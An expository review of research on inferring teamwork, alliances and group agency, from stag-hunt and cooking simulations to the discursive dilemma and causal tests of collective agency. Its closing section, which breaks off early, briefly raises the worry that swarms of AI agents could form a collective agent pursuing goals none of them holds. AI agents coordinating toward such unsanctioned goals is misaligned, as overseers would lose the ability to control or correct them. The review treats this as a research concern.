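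Infants may make some of these distinctions. In a 2007 study, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a shape struggling up a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Most of the infants, some only six months old, then reached for the helper. But when the ManyBabies consortium repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories with over 500 infants, about 49% of those who saw the social version chose the helper, no better than chance. This is strong evidence against a reliable preference for helpers at that age, at least in this test. It is weaker evidence that infants can't tell helping from hindering, since an infant could recognise the difference without preferring the helper.

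### Alliances among three or more

With two agents, the observer has to decide only whether each is cooperating or competing. A third agent makes it possible to cooperate with one agent in order to compete with another. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, describe these relationships with what they call Composable Team Hierarchies, which they build from three operations:

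- **Best response** takes a game with one agent left in it and finds the policy that is best for that agent. This is ordinary planning in an MDP.
- **Joint planning** treats several agents as one "team-agent" that controls all their actions and maximises the sum of their rewards. Each member then carries out its part of the plan.
- **Replace** takes agents whose policies are already known and makes them part of the environment, which leaves a game with fewer agents.

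If π_R is the policy of the replaced agents, the new transition probabilities are

T′(s′|s,a) = T(s′|s, a, π_R(s))

Here *a* stands for the actions of the remaining agents, who can now plan around the others as they would around a moving door.

Because each operation's output can be another's input, a few operations can describe complicated relationships. Suppose B and C are working together against A, and A knows it. The calculation first replaces A with a simple policy, such as moving at random. Joint planning then finds B and C's best plan against that policy. Replacing B and C with this plan leaves a game with A as the only player, and A's best response in that game is its policy for countering the alliance.

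Using only best response and replace gives level-K reasoning, a standard model in behavioural game theory. A level-1 agent responds to others who don't think strategically, a level-2 agent responds to level-1 agents, and so on. Level-K reasoning captures some strategic thinking but can't explain why someone would cooperate against their own interest.

The observer starts with a prior over hierarchies h and updates it after each of an agent's actions:

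P(h | states, actions) ∝ P(h) ∏ₜ P(aₜ|sₜ,h)

The likelihood is the Boltzmann rule, with Q-values that depend on whom the agent is planning with and against.

### One step that ends an alliance

Shum and colleagues tested this on a version of the stag hunt, a classic problem in game theory. Three hunters move around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point. To catch a stag, at least two hunters must enter its square together, and they share 20 points. The game ends as soon as anyone catches anything, so a hunter who goes for a hare can prevent the others from catching a stag.

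In one scene, B and C seem to be cornering a stag until C turns towards a hare at the last minute. A simplified version shows why this turn matters so much. Suppose C is on a straight path, with a stag four steps to the left and a hare two steps to the right. B is ready to help with the stag. Either C is planning jointly with B, or C expects no help and wants the hare. The observer considers these two possibilities equally likely and uses β = 1 and γ = 0.9.

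| C's step | Probability if C is on B's team | Probability if C is alone | Posterior that C is on B's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving | – | – | 50% |
| Towards the stag | 94% | 46% | 67% |
| Towards the stag | 96% | 46% | 81% |
| Towards the hare | 3% | 53% | 20% |

The third step outweighs the first two because the team loses a lot by delaying a catch worth 20 points. A lone hunter loses little by moving away from a hare worth 1 point, so two steps towards the stag are only moderate evidence of an alliance.

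In the experiment, 37 people watched nine scenes and, at three points in each, rated how likely each of the three pairs of hunters was to be cooperating, which gave 81 average judgments. The model's inferences closely matched these judgments whether all three hunters, two or none were cooperating. The inferences also changed when people's judgments did, including in a scene where A followed B towards a stag and then turned back for a hare. Averaging over all the possible hierarchies matched people's ratings better than using only the most likely one.

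In one scene, people inferred that B and C were a team sooner than the model did. Shum and colleagues suggest that people expect cooperation more often than the model's uniform prior implies, and raising the prior on cooperation brought the model's judgments closer to people's in that scene. People's judgments were also generally less certain than the model's and slower to change.

The same people also predicted each hunter's next move. The team model correlated with their predictions at above 0.7 and did better than level-K reasoning, which cannot represent joint plans.

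This is good evidence that people think about teams, but not that they do so by inverting joint plans. Hunters who cooperate in these scenes also converge on the same place, so an observer could often identify teammates just by noticing who is moving towards whom. Shum and colleagues recognise this problem and propose adding doors that one agent can open for another, so that teammates needn't be close together. The tests also used only the simplest hierarchies, so they don't show whether people can follow something like A's response to an alliance.

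### Dividing up the work

Members of a team, like someone watching them, need to know what the others are doing. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied simulated cooks who share a kitchen and can't talk. To make a salad, they have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, put both on a plate and deliver it. Sometimes it is best for the cooks to do different jobs, but when a counter divides the kitchen, one has to pass the tomato to another who can reach the knife.

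The researchers' algorithm, Bayesian Delegation, keeps a probability for every way of allocating jobs to cooks. With two cooks and two jobs there are four allocations, two in which the cooks share a job and two in which they split up. The prior favours jobs that are quick to finish and rules out those that can't start yet. After every step, each cook applies Bayes' rule:

P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) ∏ₜ ∏ᵢ exp(βQᵢ(sₜ,aᵢₜ))

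Qᵢ is the value of cook i's action for the job that the allocation gives that cook. Each cook then does its part of the most likely allocation. Two cooks with the same job plan jointly, while two with different jobs each predict the other's movements and plan around them.

Each cook infers its own job the same way it infers the others' jobs, from what all the cooks have seen, and ignores what it privately meant to do. This helps the cooks' beliefs converge. If two cooks both start towards the lettuce, the one whose movements fit that job less well can give way.

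The table shows the average number of steps different kinds of cook took across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 steps.

| Kind of cook | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| The same prior, but never updates it | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Updates, but starts with a uniform prior | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Never shares a job | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Ignores what the others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 |

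With two cooks, most of the benefit came from the prior, and updating it by watching the other cook saved only about two steps. With three cooks, updating saved nearly seven. It mattered most for recipes that cooks could complete in several orders, where cooks who didn't update could get stuck, each holding an ingredient and waiting for the other to put one down.

Bayesian Delegation also worked with unfamiliar partners. Two cooks that ignored each other took 71 steps, but replacing one with a Bayesian Delegation cook cut this to 59. Averaged over all kinds of partner, though, it was hardly better than the version with a uniform prior (48.3 steps against 48.8). In a separate experiment, 45 people watched pairs of cooks and judged which jobs they were doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their answers better than any alternative.

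### Recovering each agent's reward

These models assume that the observer already knows the rewards, such as what a stag or a salad is worth. In multi-agent IRL, the observer instead computes each agent's reward function from recordings of all the agents. In the closely related problem of inverse game theory, the observer recovers players' payoffs from how they play a game.

Both usually assume that the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. This adds a new kind of ambiguity, because the same rewards can produce more than one equilibrium. In a stag hunt with two hunters, hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to hares would get 1 point instead of 10. Both taking hares is also an equilibrium, because hunting a stag alone earns nothing.

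An observer who sees both hunters take hares can infer only that each values a hare at least as much as a failed stag hunt. This condition doesn't depend on the value of a shared stag, which could be 0 or 1,000. The hunters may value a shared stag highly and take hares only because they don't trust each other.

Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, object to another part of the usual approach, which is that it typically assumes that the agents know one another's rewards. Strangers on a team have to work these out as they go, and may get them wrong. Their method, MIRL-ToM, has two stages:

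1. List some typical reward functions, called profiles. For a rescue team, one profile might value searching for victims and another treating them. Use Bayes' rule to estimate, at each step, how likely each agent's teammates would have thought each profile, given what that agent had done so far.
2. Take one agent at a time and apply maximum-entropy IRL to its behaviour. While testing a reward function for that agent, simulate its teammates according to what it would have believed about them at the time.

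The second stage replaces one hard problem with several familiar ones, because each agent responds to its beliefs about its teammates and the observer does not need to find an equilibrium for the whole team.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated agents with different roles in a search-and-rescue task. It could recover their rewards whether or not the agents knew each other's goals in advance, but the results depended heavily on the list of profiles. The estimates were good when the profiles were close to the true rewards, but the second stage did not converge when the list included profiles with the opposite goals. This is a serious limitation, because the method is less useful to an observer who already knows roughly what the agents want.

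### Too many possible alliances

All these calculations become much harder as groups grow. The table shows the number of ways to divide agents into teams, including teams of one, and the number of ways to give each agent one of four jobs.

| Agents | Ways to form teams | Ways to assign four jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 64 |
| 5 | 52 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 115,975 | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 52 trillion | about 1.1 trillion |

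The number of team hierarchies is even larger, because it also depends on what each agent thinks the others are planning. Sampling can help, but people watching a crowd don't consider trillions of alliances.

Shum and colleagues suggest that people narrow down who is working with whom using visible signs of membership, such as clothes or language, and note that this can produce biases. They think an observer of a very large group may have to ignore individual minds. Wang and colleagues expect large teams to rely more on hierarchies, norms and conventions, so that members know what to do without having to infer it from one another. An observer can also simplify the problem by modelling a whole team as one mind.

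### Groups as sides in a conflict

*Toward a computational theory of social groups* (Pietraszewski, 2022) proposes a different account of how people represent groups, at least in conflicts. It starts from the fact that after A attacks B, a third party C can become involved in only four ways. Two of these suggest that C is on A's side, and the other two that C is on B's.

| After A attacks B | Name | Who seems to be in a group |
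|---|---|---|
| A attacks C | Generalisation | B and C |
| C attacks B | Alliance | A and C |
| B attacks C | Displacement | A and C |
| C attacks A | Defence | B and C |

On this account, to think that two people are in a group is to expect them to fill these roles towards each other. One incident isn't enough to show that B and C are in a group. C might attack A only because the attack on B was wrong, and would then have no reason to take B's side in other fights.

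The theory can handle large groups because a whole set of people can fill one role. For example, we can think of Britain and the United States as being on the same side in the Second World War without considering millions of soldiers. Pietraszewski acknowledges that this shortcut makes groups seem more uniform than they are. The theory also explains why the two sides in a civil war can become one group when a foreign army invades, since who sides with whom depends on who else is involved. But the theory is mostly a proposal about what to look for, and many of its predictions have yet to be tested. It also leaves out cooperation without conflict, which Pietraszewski says will require adding other kinds of event.

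Qi, Vul and colleagues (2022), in *Triadic conflict "primitives" can be reduced to welfare trade-off ratios*, argue that something simpler underlies the four patterns. They write A's utility as

u_A = v_A + λv_B

where v_A and v_B are the two agents' payoffs and λ is how much A values B's. This λ does the same job as ρ in the model of helping and hindering. If A and C both attack B, both have a negative λ towards B. Each benefits from the other's attacks, so they will typically come to value each other. The same idea covers friends who never fight anyone.

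Pietraszewski replies that many species have relationships between pairs but far fewer have alliances, so pairwise values can't be all that a mind needs to represent groups. That is a fair point about the values alone, but Qi and colleagues also rely on a rule about how three relationships fit together. The rule has exceptions, since two gangs can attack the same shop and still be enemies. Qi and colleagues concede that some groups don't fit their account, such as the US Congress, whose members belong to the same group even if many of them can't stand each other.

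Phillips raises a different objection in *Shared Intentionality and the Representation of Groups*. He thinks the ordinary concept of a group depends more on shared intentions than on who attacks whom. He adapts one of Pietraszewski's examples, in which a passing driver throws a stone at someone waiting for a bus. If everyone at the stop threw a stone back at the same moment, Phillips argues, we wouldn't call them a group unless each intended that they attack the driver *together*. He cites studies in which people who moved in synchrony seemed more like a group, but only to observers who thought they meant to move together. He allows that infants and baboons may have a "thin" concept of a group like Pietraszewski's, while adults also have a "thick" one that includes shared intentions.

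Pietraszewski replies that Phillips has this backwards, and that intentions matter to us because they help predict whose side people will take next time. He adds that one volley of stones is too little evidence under his theory anyway. This answers the bus-stop example, but Pietraszewski would still count people who would reliably take one another's side as a group even if they never intended to act together, and Phillips would not.

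Joint planning in the stag hunt is closer to Phillips's view, because each hunter chooses its actions as part of a plan for the whole team. However, participants in that experiment rated only whether the hunters were cooperating, so they might have given the same ratings to hunters who each expected the others to go for the stag and joined in for their own share.

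## Attributing beliefs and goals to a whole group

An observer who treats a team as one mind no longer has to work out every alliance inside it. People often talk this way, as when they say that a company wants a new image or that a government believes its neighbour is bluffing. Whether such talk can be literally true is an old legal question. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Adrianna Jenkins writes that the English judge Sir Edward Coke held in 1612 that corporations can't commit treason because they have no souls. When the US Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that corporations could spend freely on political campaigns, Justice Stevens objected that they have "no thoughts, no desires".

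### What people mean

"Acme wants to expand" may be shorthand for what Acme's directors want, or it may be about Acme itself. Some statements about companies are clearly about the company itself. For example, Acme can be in debt when none of its employees or shareholders is, or be free of debt when all of them owe money.

In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) gave eight short stories to 116 students and staff at Yale to find out whether people treat beliefs and desires in the same way. In one story, a community association settles on classic rock for an event because some members want punk and hate classical music, while others want classical and dislike punk. In another, the members of a group that campaigns against the death penalty set up a separate history society with exactly the same membership.

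A third of the participants rated, from 1 (no) to 7 (yes), whether the group had a certain belief or desire. The others rated either whether any member had it or whether each member did. In the four stories like the one about music, participants tended to agree that the group had the belief or desire, and agreed much less that any member did. The pattern reversed in the four stories like the one about the history society. For example, participants were more willing to say that the members wanted to fight the death penalty than that the society did.

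This is good evidence that people don't always use a group's name as shorthand for its members. However, "the association prefers classic rock" may mean only that it chose classic rock, which needn't imply a state of mind. Different participants also answered the different questions, so the experiment doesn't show that any one person attributed a wish to the association while denying it to every member.

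Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) argue in *Thinking things and feeling things* that people generally do take such statements to be about various members of the group. The two findings are compatible if people think of the members by default but can think of the group itself when a story rules the members out, as the music story was designed to do.

### Companies that plan but don't feel

People attribute beliefs and intentions to a company more readily than feelings. *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* (Sytsma and Machery, 2008) discusses a study in which Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how weird or natural ten sentences about the Acme Corporation sounded, on a seven-point scale where low numbers meant weird. The five sentences about beliefs, intentions and decisions, such as "Acme Corp. intends to release a new product this January", had average ratings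 between 5.2 and 6.6. The five about feelings and experiences, such as great joy or vividly imagining a purple square, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people are unwilling to attribute to groups any state that requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be in that state.

Sytsma and Machery object that a company differs from a person in many ways besides consciousness, including its organisation and behaviour. Calling Acme depressed may sound odd to people because the company doesn't behave as depressed people do. A fairer test would compare two things that behave alike.

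Scientific American describes another explanation, that people attribute feelings only to creatures with the right kind of body. Phelan disputes this in *the analytic functionalists were probably right*, reporting that people willingly attribute feelings to robots if the description of the robot emphasises the role the feeling plays. Phelan and his colleagues also point out that if people took the sentences about Acme to be about its staff, the ratings don't show what people think a group itself could feel.

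The difference in the ratings is large and fits the way people talk about companies, but the explanation for it is much less certain.

### Scanning people who think about companies

People might mean the group itself and still think about it quite differently from how they think about a person. In their second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people as they read statements about a man, a company or neither. In one statement, George Hailwood was sure rutabaga production was going down. In a second version, United Food Corp. was sure of it, and in a third, the statistics showed a decline. Each participant saw only one version of each statement, and the statements about companies mentioned no individuals.

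The researchers had first located the brain regions that responded more in each participant to stories about someone's beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. These were the right temporo-parietal junction, the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus. All three were more active for statements about the man and about the company than for the statistics, and none showed a significant difference between the man and the company.

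Participants also predicted what Hailwood or the company would do, such as whether they would recall contaminated asparagus or cover up the incident. Again, brain responses to the two did not differ significantly. But this task had no equivalent of the statistics, so the researchers could compare activity only with rest. In the right temporo-parietal junction, which responds most selectively to beliefs, activity was no higher than at rest for either the man or the company, so the result there is little evidence that participants used the region to think about either.

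Activity in the same region doesn't prove that the brain is doing the same calculation each time, since one region can contribute to several kinds of thinking. With 19 people, a small difference would be easy to miss. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been thinking of individual members to some extent, which would explain the results without any idea of a group mind. The scans are of the observers, so they aren't evidence about whether a company has beliefs.

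### Minds and blame

Jenkins and colleagues cite earlier research that found that the more mind people attribute to a group, the less they attribute to its members. In the first of four online experiments, 24 people rated 20 groups, from blondes to the US Marine Corps, on how far the group had a mind of its own, in the sense of planning, intending and thinking for itself. They also rated the mind of the average member. Across the 20 groups, the two ratings correlated at −0.60. When the experiment was repeated with 18 people and 20 other groups, the correlation was −0.71.

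Blondes and marines differ in many ways besides cohesiveness, so the next two experiments varied how cohesive a group seemed. In one, 62 people read about student clubs. Some read that the members of a drama club were all final-year students from the same town who shared a house, and others read that its members came from all over the world and lived all over the city. In the other, 25 people watched animated fish, which were either alike and swimming in formation or of different sizes and swimming in all directions. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

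| | Cohesive clubs | Loose clubs | Coordinated fish | Uncoordinated fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind of the group | 4.48 | 3.15 | 4.72 | 3.36 |
| Mind of the average member | 5.43 | 6.05 | 2.52 | 5.16 |
| Group's responsibility for what the group does | 5.16 | 3.89 | 5.28 | 3.36 |
| Member's responsibility for what the group does | 4.49 | 3.38 | 4.16 | 2.68 |
| Member's responsibility for its own actions | 5.87 | 6.04 | 2.80 | 5.44 |

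People held members more responsible for what their group did when the group was cohesive and seemed to have a mind of its own. They held the coordinated fish less responsible for their own individual actions, but the corresponding difference for the clubs was not significant.

The trade-off was much smaller for clubs than for fish, and people still attributed more mind to a member of a cohesive club than to the club itself. Cohesion could also affect each judgment separately, so attributing a mind to the group may not cause people to attribute less to its members. Some trade-off would still be reasonable, because if a shared plan explains why every fish turned left, an observer has less reason to look for a separate goal in each fish.

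### Three judges and an inconsistent court

Even if people routinely attribute minds to groups, they could always be wrong. The best-known argument that they are sometimes right, by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, starts with a problem about voting. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) traces the problem to Kornhauser and Sager's work on panels of judges.

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a woman owes damages. They all accept that she does if and only if there was a valid contract and she broke it.

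| | Was the contract valid? | Did she break it? | Does she owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's opinions are consistent, but the majority's are not. By majority vote, the contract was valid, the woman broke it, and she owes nothing. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, because the court has to choose between following the majority of its members on every question and being rational as a whole.

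The problem needn't be rare. If each judge were equally likely to answer yes or no to each of the first two questions, independently of everything else, the problem would arise in about 9% of cases. As the panel grew, this figure would approach 25%.

A cleverer way of counting votes doesn't solve it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions connected like these, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions, which Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, sets out:

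- It works for any consistent opinions that the members may have.
- It gives every member's opinions equal weight.
- It settles each question using only the members' opinions on that question, and treats all the questions in the same way.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of opinions.

The usual solution is to give up the third condition. The court can vote on the first two questions and deduce the answer to the last. The woman then owes damages, although two of the three judges think she doesn't. Or the court can vote only on damages and adjust its findings on the contract to fit the result.

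A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose damages also require that the claim was made in time, and each judge thinks a different one of the three conditions is unmet. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so the court awards damages even though every judge thinks the woman doesn't owe them.

List and Pettit conclude that a group which has to be consistent can't adopt the majority's opinion on every question. It has to form some beliefs of its own, and they think we couldn't understand its behaviour by looking only at what its members believe.

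### Pettit's conditions for a group agent

Being consistent isn't enough to make a group an agent. Pettit describes five elements of group agency:

1. The group pursues its goals flexibly in varied circumstances. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child are acting together, but nothing in how they are organised determines what they would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff.
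2. The members knowingly play their parts and accept that others will play theirs. They needn't be willing. Someone who takes a job in a factory only to avoid starving still counts. Pettit thinks ant colonies and beehives are agents too, but that human groups can't work so automatically.
3. The members accept some voice as settling what the group thinks and wants. The simplest case is a single spokesperson, though such a group may be no more than a dictator with helpers.
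4. Without a dictator, the members have to construct this voice. For example, they can vote on each question, check the result against their earlier votes, and discuss which vote to reverse if they find a conflict.
5. The group can commit itself to what it says. A woman who says she wants to move house can later explain that she had misjudged her own feelings. A company can't use that excuse, because its authorised statement decides what it intends instead of reporting it.

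On Pettit's account, a group's official statement should be better evidence of its intentions than a person's remark is of hers, but only because the members have agreed to act on the statement. If a company announces that safety comes first while its managers keep rewarding speed, an observer has good reason to doubt that the company intends to put safety first.

### Individuals and their rules

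Moen accepts the theorem but denies that it shows that the group has a mind. He applies a principle of parsimony: we should attribute no more intelligence to a system than we need to explain what it does. He argues that the intelligence of the individual judges is enough to explain what the group does.

One reason is that somebody sets the agenda. If Judge B chooses the questions and wants the woman to owe nothing, B can put only the question of damages to a vote. Another is that members can vote against their real opinions. Suppose the court votes on the questions about the contract and deduces the verdict from the results. If B and C care mainly about the verdict, B can deny that the contract was valid and C can deny that the woman broke it. The court then rejects both claims, so she owes nothing. If B and C vote sincerely instead, Moen takes this as a sign that they care more about the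 court's reasons than its verdict. Social choice theorists have proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, practically every procedure except dictatorship allows such manipulation.

When members vote strategically, a group can end up with beliefs that make sense only once we look at the members. Suppose three judges, A, B and C, must decide whether a woman owes anything for breaking a contract. All three think the contract was valid, but B and C think she kept to it. Unsure how the others will vote, B and C both deny that there was a valid contract, to make sure she owes nothing. The court then finds that there was no valid contract, although every judge believes there was one. An observer who treated the court as a single agent would wonder how it missed something so obvious. Moen concludes that group agency is a fiction, though often a useful one for describing, justifying or predicting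 what people do together.

The example shows that the court can be a poor guide to the truth, but it can still be an agent. People also have false beliefs, for instance after a stroke, that we can explain only by looking inside their brains.

Moen's claim that the members' preferences determine the outcome also depends on B and C wanting the same kind of thing. Suppose B cares most about the court recognising the contract, and C cares most about the verdict. If the court votes on the first two questions, C denies that the woman broke the contract, and she owes nothing. If it votes only on damages, B votes to award them, because only that verdict implies a valid contract, and the woman has to pay. The judges have the same opinions and preferences in both cases, so the difference comes from the procedure. Moen can reasonably reply that the procedure is part of the judges' environment, but then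 the explanation requires both the individuals and their rules.

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects more directly that List and Pettit's conclusion doesn't follow. They infer that facts about a group don't readily reduce to facts about its members, because the group's belief about one question may depend on the members' opinions about others. But anyone who knows the rule and how the judges voted on the contract can calculate what the court will say about damages, even though the judges' opinions about damages aren't enough on their own.

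This objection seems right to members of either camp who care about prediction, but a belief we can calculate from votes and rules may still be real. Physicists can explain a gas's temperature by the motion of its molecules without concluding that gases have no temperature. If having a belief means fitting a pattern that predicts behaviour, as Dennett holds, a court that reasons consistently from one ruling to the next can have beliefs. If it means having an inner state of the kind Fodor describes, the voting argument gives no reason to think the court has any such states beyond those of its judges.

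## Testing whether a group behaves as one agent

Moen and Pettit largely agree about what the court does but disagree about whether to call it an agent. Evidence could answer the narrower question of whether attributing one set of goals and beliefs to the group predicts what it does, including when conditions change.

### One mind for two players

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, assume that it does, because this saves a lot of work. They consider a person and a robot who cooperate in a maze to get one of four coloured gems. The robot can fetch keys and open doors, but only the person can pick up a gem. An observer who modelled them separately would have to work out what the person wants, what the robot thinks the person wants, and what the person expects the robot to understand. Ying and colleagues instead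 treat the pair as one mind with a goal g and a joint plan π_g, which produces the person's instruction u and both players' actions:

P(g | u, a₁, a₂) ∝ P(g) P(u|π_g) ∏ₜ P(a₁ₜ|π_g) P(a₂ₜ|π_g)

The action terms follow the Boltzmann rule. For the instruction, a program finds the best plan for each gem and picks out the robot's important jobs, such as handing over a key. A language model then estimates how likely someone is to ask for those jobs in those words.

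In one maze, the person can walk straight to the green gem, while the robot and the other gems are behind a red door and a blue door. The person asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The request makes the green gem an unlikely goal, because the person could get it without help. The red gem is also unlikely, because it is nearer the red door.

The researchers compared the model with the judgments of 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. Its correlation with their average judgments was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. Instructions helped most at the start, when people gave the true gem a probability of 51% with instructions and 23% without. By the end, both groups gave it more than 90%.

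Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model is odd, since two players with one mind would have no reason to talk, but they defend it as an approximation. It should mislead when the players don't share a plan. Suppose the person heads for the blue gem but the robot has misheard and heads for the red one. Each step towards a player's own gem has a probability of 88%, as on the walker's path with β = 1. Whichever goal the observer considers, one player is going the right way and the other the wrong way, so the posterior stays at 50%. Yet after three turns, the steps are about 400 times as likely if the players have different goals as if they share one. The model can't detect this, because it considers only shared goals.

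Smaller departures from the best plan can also cause errors. Ying and colleagues noticed that the inferences were sensitive to a person standing idle, and real people may prefer to leave more of the work to the robot.

### Couples and price changes

Economists routinely model a household as one agent, using the theory of a single consumer. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested this assumption. If a household has one utility function, its purchases must satisfy a symmetry condition. If the price of coffee rises by a penny and the household gets just enough extra money to stay as well off as before, it will probably buy a little more tea. If the price of tea rises by a penny instead, with the same kind of compensation, the household's purchases of coffee must rise by the same number of cups. Both numbers measure how readily the household swaps one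 drink for the other, and the condition applies to every pair of goods.

A single utility function also implies income pooling, meaning that it doesn't matter which member earns the money. To see how a couple could violate this, suppose Ann and Bob maximise

μ log(spending on Ann) + (1 − μ) log(spending on Bob)

They then spend a share μ of their money on Ann. Suppose also that μ, her bargaining weight, equals her share of their income. If they have £1,000 a month and she earns £400 of it, they spend £400 on her. If she gets a £100 rise and he takes a £100 cut, they spend £500 on her, although their total income and all prices are unchanged. As long as μ stays fixed, the couple has an ordinary utility function, so an observer who never saw their shares of income change would take them for a single consumer. If prices also affect μ, the couple can violate symmetry too.

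Using surveys of household spending in Canada, Browning and Chiappori rejected both symmetry and income pooling for two-person households, but they did not reject symmetry for people living alone. The people living alone are a useful control, because faulty surveys or equations should have led to a rejection for them as well.

Browning and Chiappori's alternative, the collective model, gives each member separate preferences and assumes only that the outcome is efficient, meaning nobody could be better off without making someone else worse off. The couple's purchases can then depart from symmetry, but only in a restricted pattern, because every departure comes from a change in the single number μ. The Canadian couples' purchases fitted this pattern, but that is weaker evidence than a rejection because the test might not detect an inefficient household.

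Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, worked out what economists can test when prices don't vary. The tests can use anything that affects bargaining but not preferences. If a shift in income has twice the effect of a new divorce law on what Ann and Bob spend on her clothes, it must also have twice the effect on what they spend on his clothes and on everything else, because both changes affect spending only through μ.

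In 2014, Orazio Attanasio and Valérie Lechene also found evidence that households in Mexico made efficient decisions. But Christopher Udry found in 1994 that rural households in Burkina Faso farmed women's plots less intensively than otherwise similar plots held by men, which suggests that they could have grown more by moving resources between plots. Some households may therefore fit neither model.

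Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, mention that one can also object on principle to treating a household as a single consumer, because economics normally starts from individuals. The Canadian result is a better reason to object, since it could have come out the other way. It doesn't show that couples aren't group agents in Pettit's sense, because a couple can make decisions and stick to them while the balance of power between its members shifts. Passing the test wouldn't have shown much unity either, because a household in which one person decides everything would also pass.

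### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test for any kind of group. Like Dennett, they care about whether an attribution of agency predicts behaviour. The test compares a detailed model of the members with a simple model that has fewer decision-makers, and needs a translation between the two:

1. Intervene in the detailed model, for instance by changing what an action leads to. Work out how the members respond, and translate the result into the terms of the simple model.
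2. Translate the intervention first, and work out how the single decision-maker in the simple model would respond.
3. Check that the two answers agree for every intervention that the translation covers.

The first example is the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning, which trains two components together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor maximises the critic's prediction, while the critic minimises its own error, so neither maximises the reward itself. A standard method for inferring incentives from a diagram of the system suggests that neither component has an incentive to influence the world, although the system as a whole seems to have one.

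Suppose button A turns on a light 20% of the time and button B does so 80% of the time. A reward follows 90% of the time if the light is on and 10% of the time if it is off. Button A therefore brings a reward 26% of the time and button B 74%. The critic learns these rates and the actor presses B. If the rewards for light and darkness are swapped, A's rate becomes 74% and B's 26%, the critic learns the new rates, and the actor presses A. A simple model with one agent that wants the reward predicts both choices, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it always does in a one-step problem like this.

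The result depends on which interventions the translation covers. If someone stopped the critic from learning before changing the rules, the actor would keep pressing B. The simple model has no critic, so it can't represent this change.

Two agents can share a goal and still fail the test. Suppose they each get 2 points if both choose option 1, 1 point if both choose option 0, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick option 1 for both. Two agents who each make the best response to the other's choice can get stuck on option 0. They pass if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice.

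Anything behaves like an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so the test also has to exclude trivial agents. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy would change under some change in the rest of the system. They prove that components with fixed policies can't together form a non-trivial agent. For example, a hundred heaters that each come on below 18°C react to the temperature, but if someone rewired them to cool the building, they would still come on below 18°C. The proof assumes that the simple model keeps all the information the components act on.

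This does not necessarily rule out agents made of language models. Their weights usually stay fixed during use, but they adapt to what they read. If the simple model leaves out part of what they read, its decision-maker's policy may have to change to match their behaviour, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

### Five countries and three voting rules

Jørgensen and colleagues' second example measures how nearly a group passes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world's, a citizen's utility is

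U = aq − bq² − dQ²

The values of a, b and d vary between citizens. The interventions reduce a, as a tax or a campaign might. The simple model replaces the citizens with five countries, each with one utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to map changes in the citizens' preferences to changes in the countries' preferences, then tested its predictions on another 500. The baseline always predicts the pollution level that would occur without any intervention.

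| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. That total has the same form as each citizen's utility, so the country model was certain to fit. The remaining error comes from estimating the model. The result for median voting is more informative because it was not guaranteed in advance.

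A random dictator is one citizen, drawn by lot, who decides for the whole country. The country model did worse than the baseline in this case because the network has to give one number without information about which citizen was drawn. Once the citizen is drawn, though, each country acts exactly as that single agent would. The country lacks a *stable* set of preferences, and a model that assigned probabilities to a range of outcomes might do better.

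The simulation makes several assumptions that favour the country model. Every citizen responds optimally to everyone else, and the utility functions differ only in their parameters. Jørgensen and colleagues also assume that the interventions don't change how strongly a country reacts to world pollution, which they know to be true only for the first rule. Each country votes on a single number, so the inconsistent majorities of the discursive dilemma can't arise. The researchers present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism.

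### Cheating in a swarm

The test matters for AI partly because companies now run large numbers of AI agents together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that simple systems might form a collective agent with goals that none of them has.

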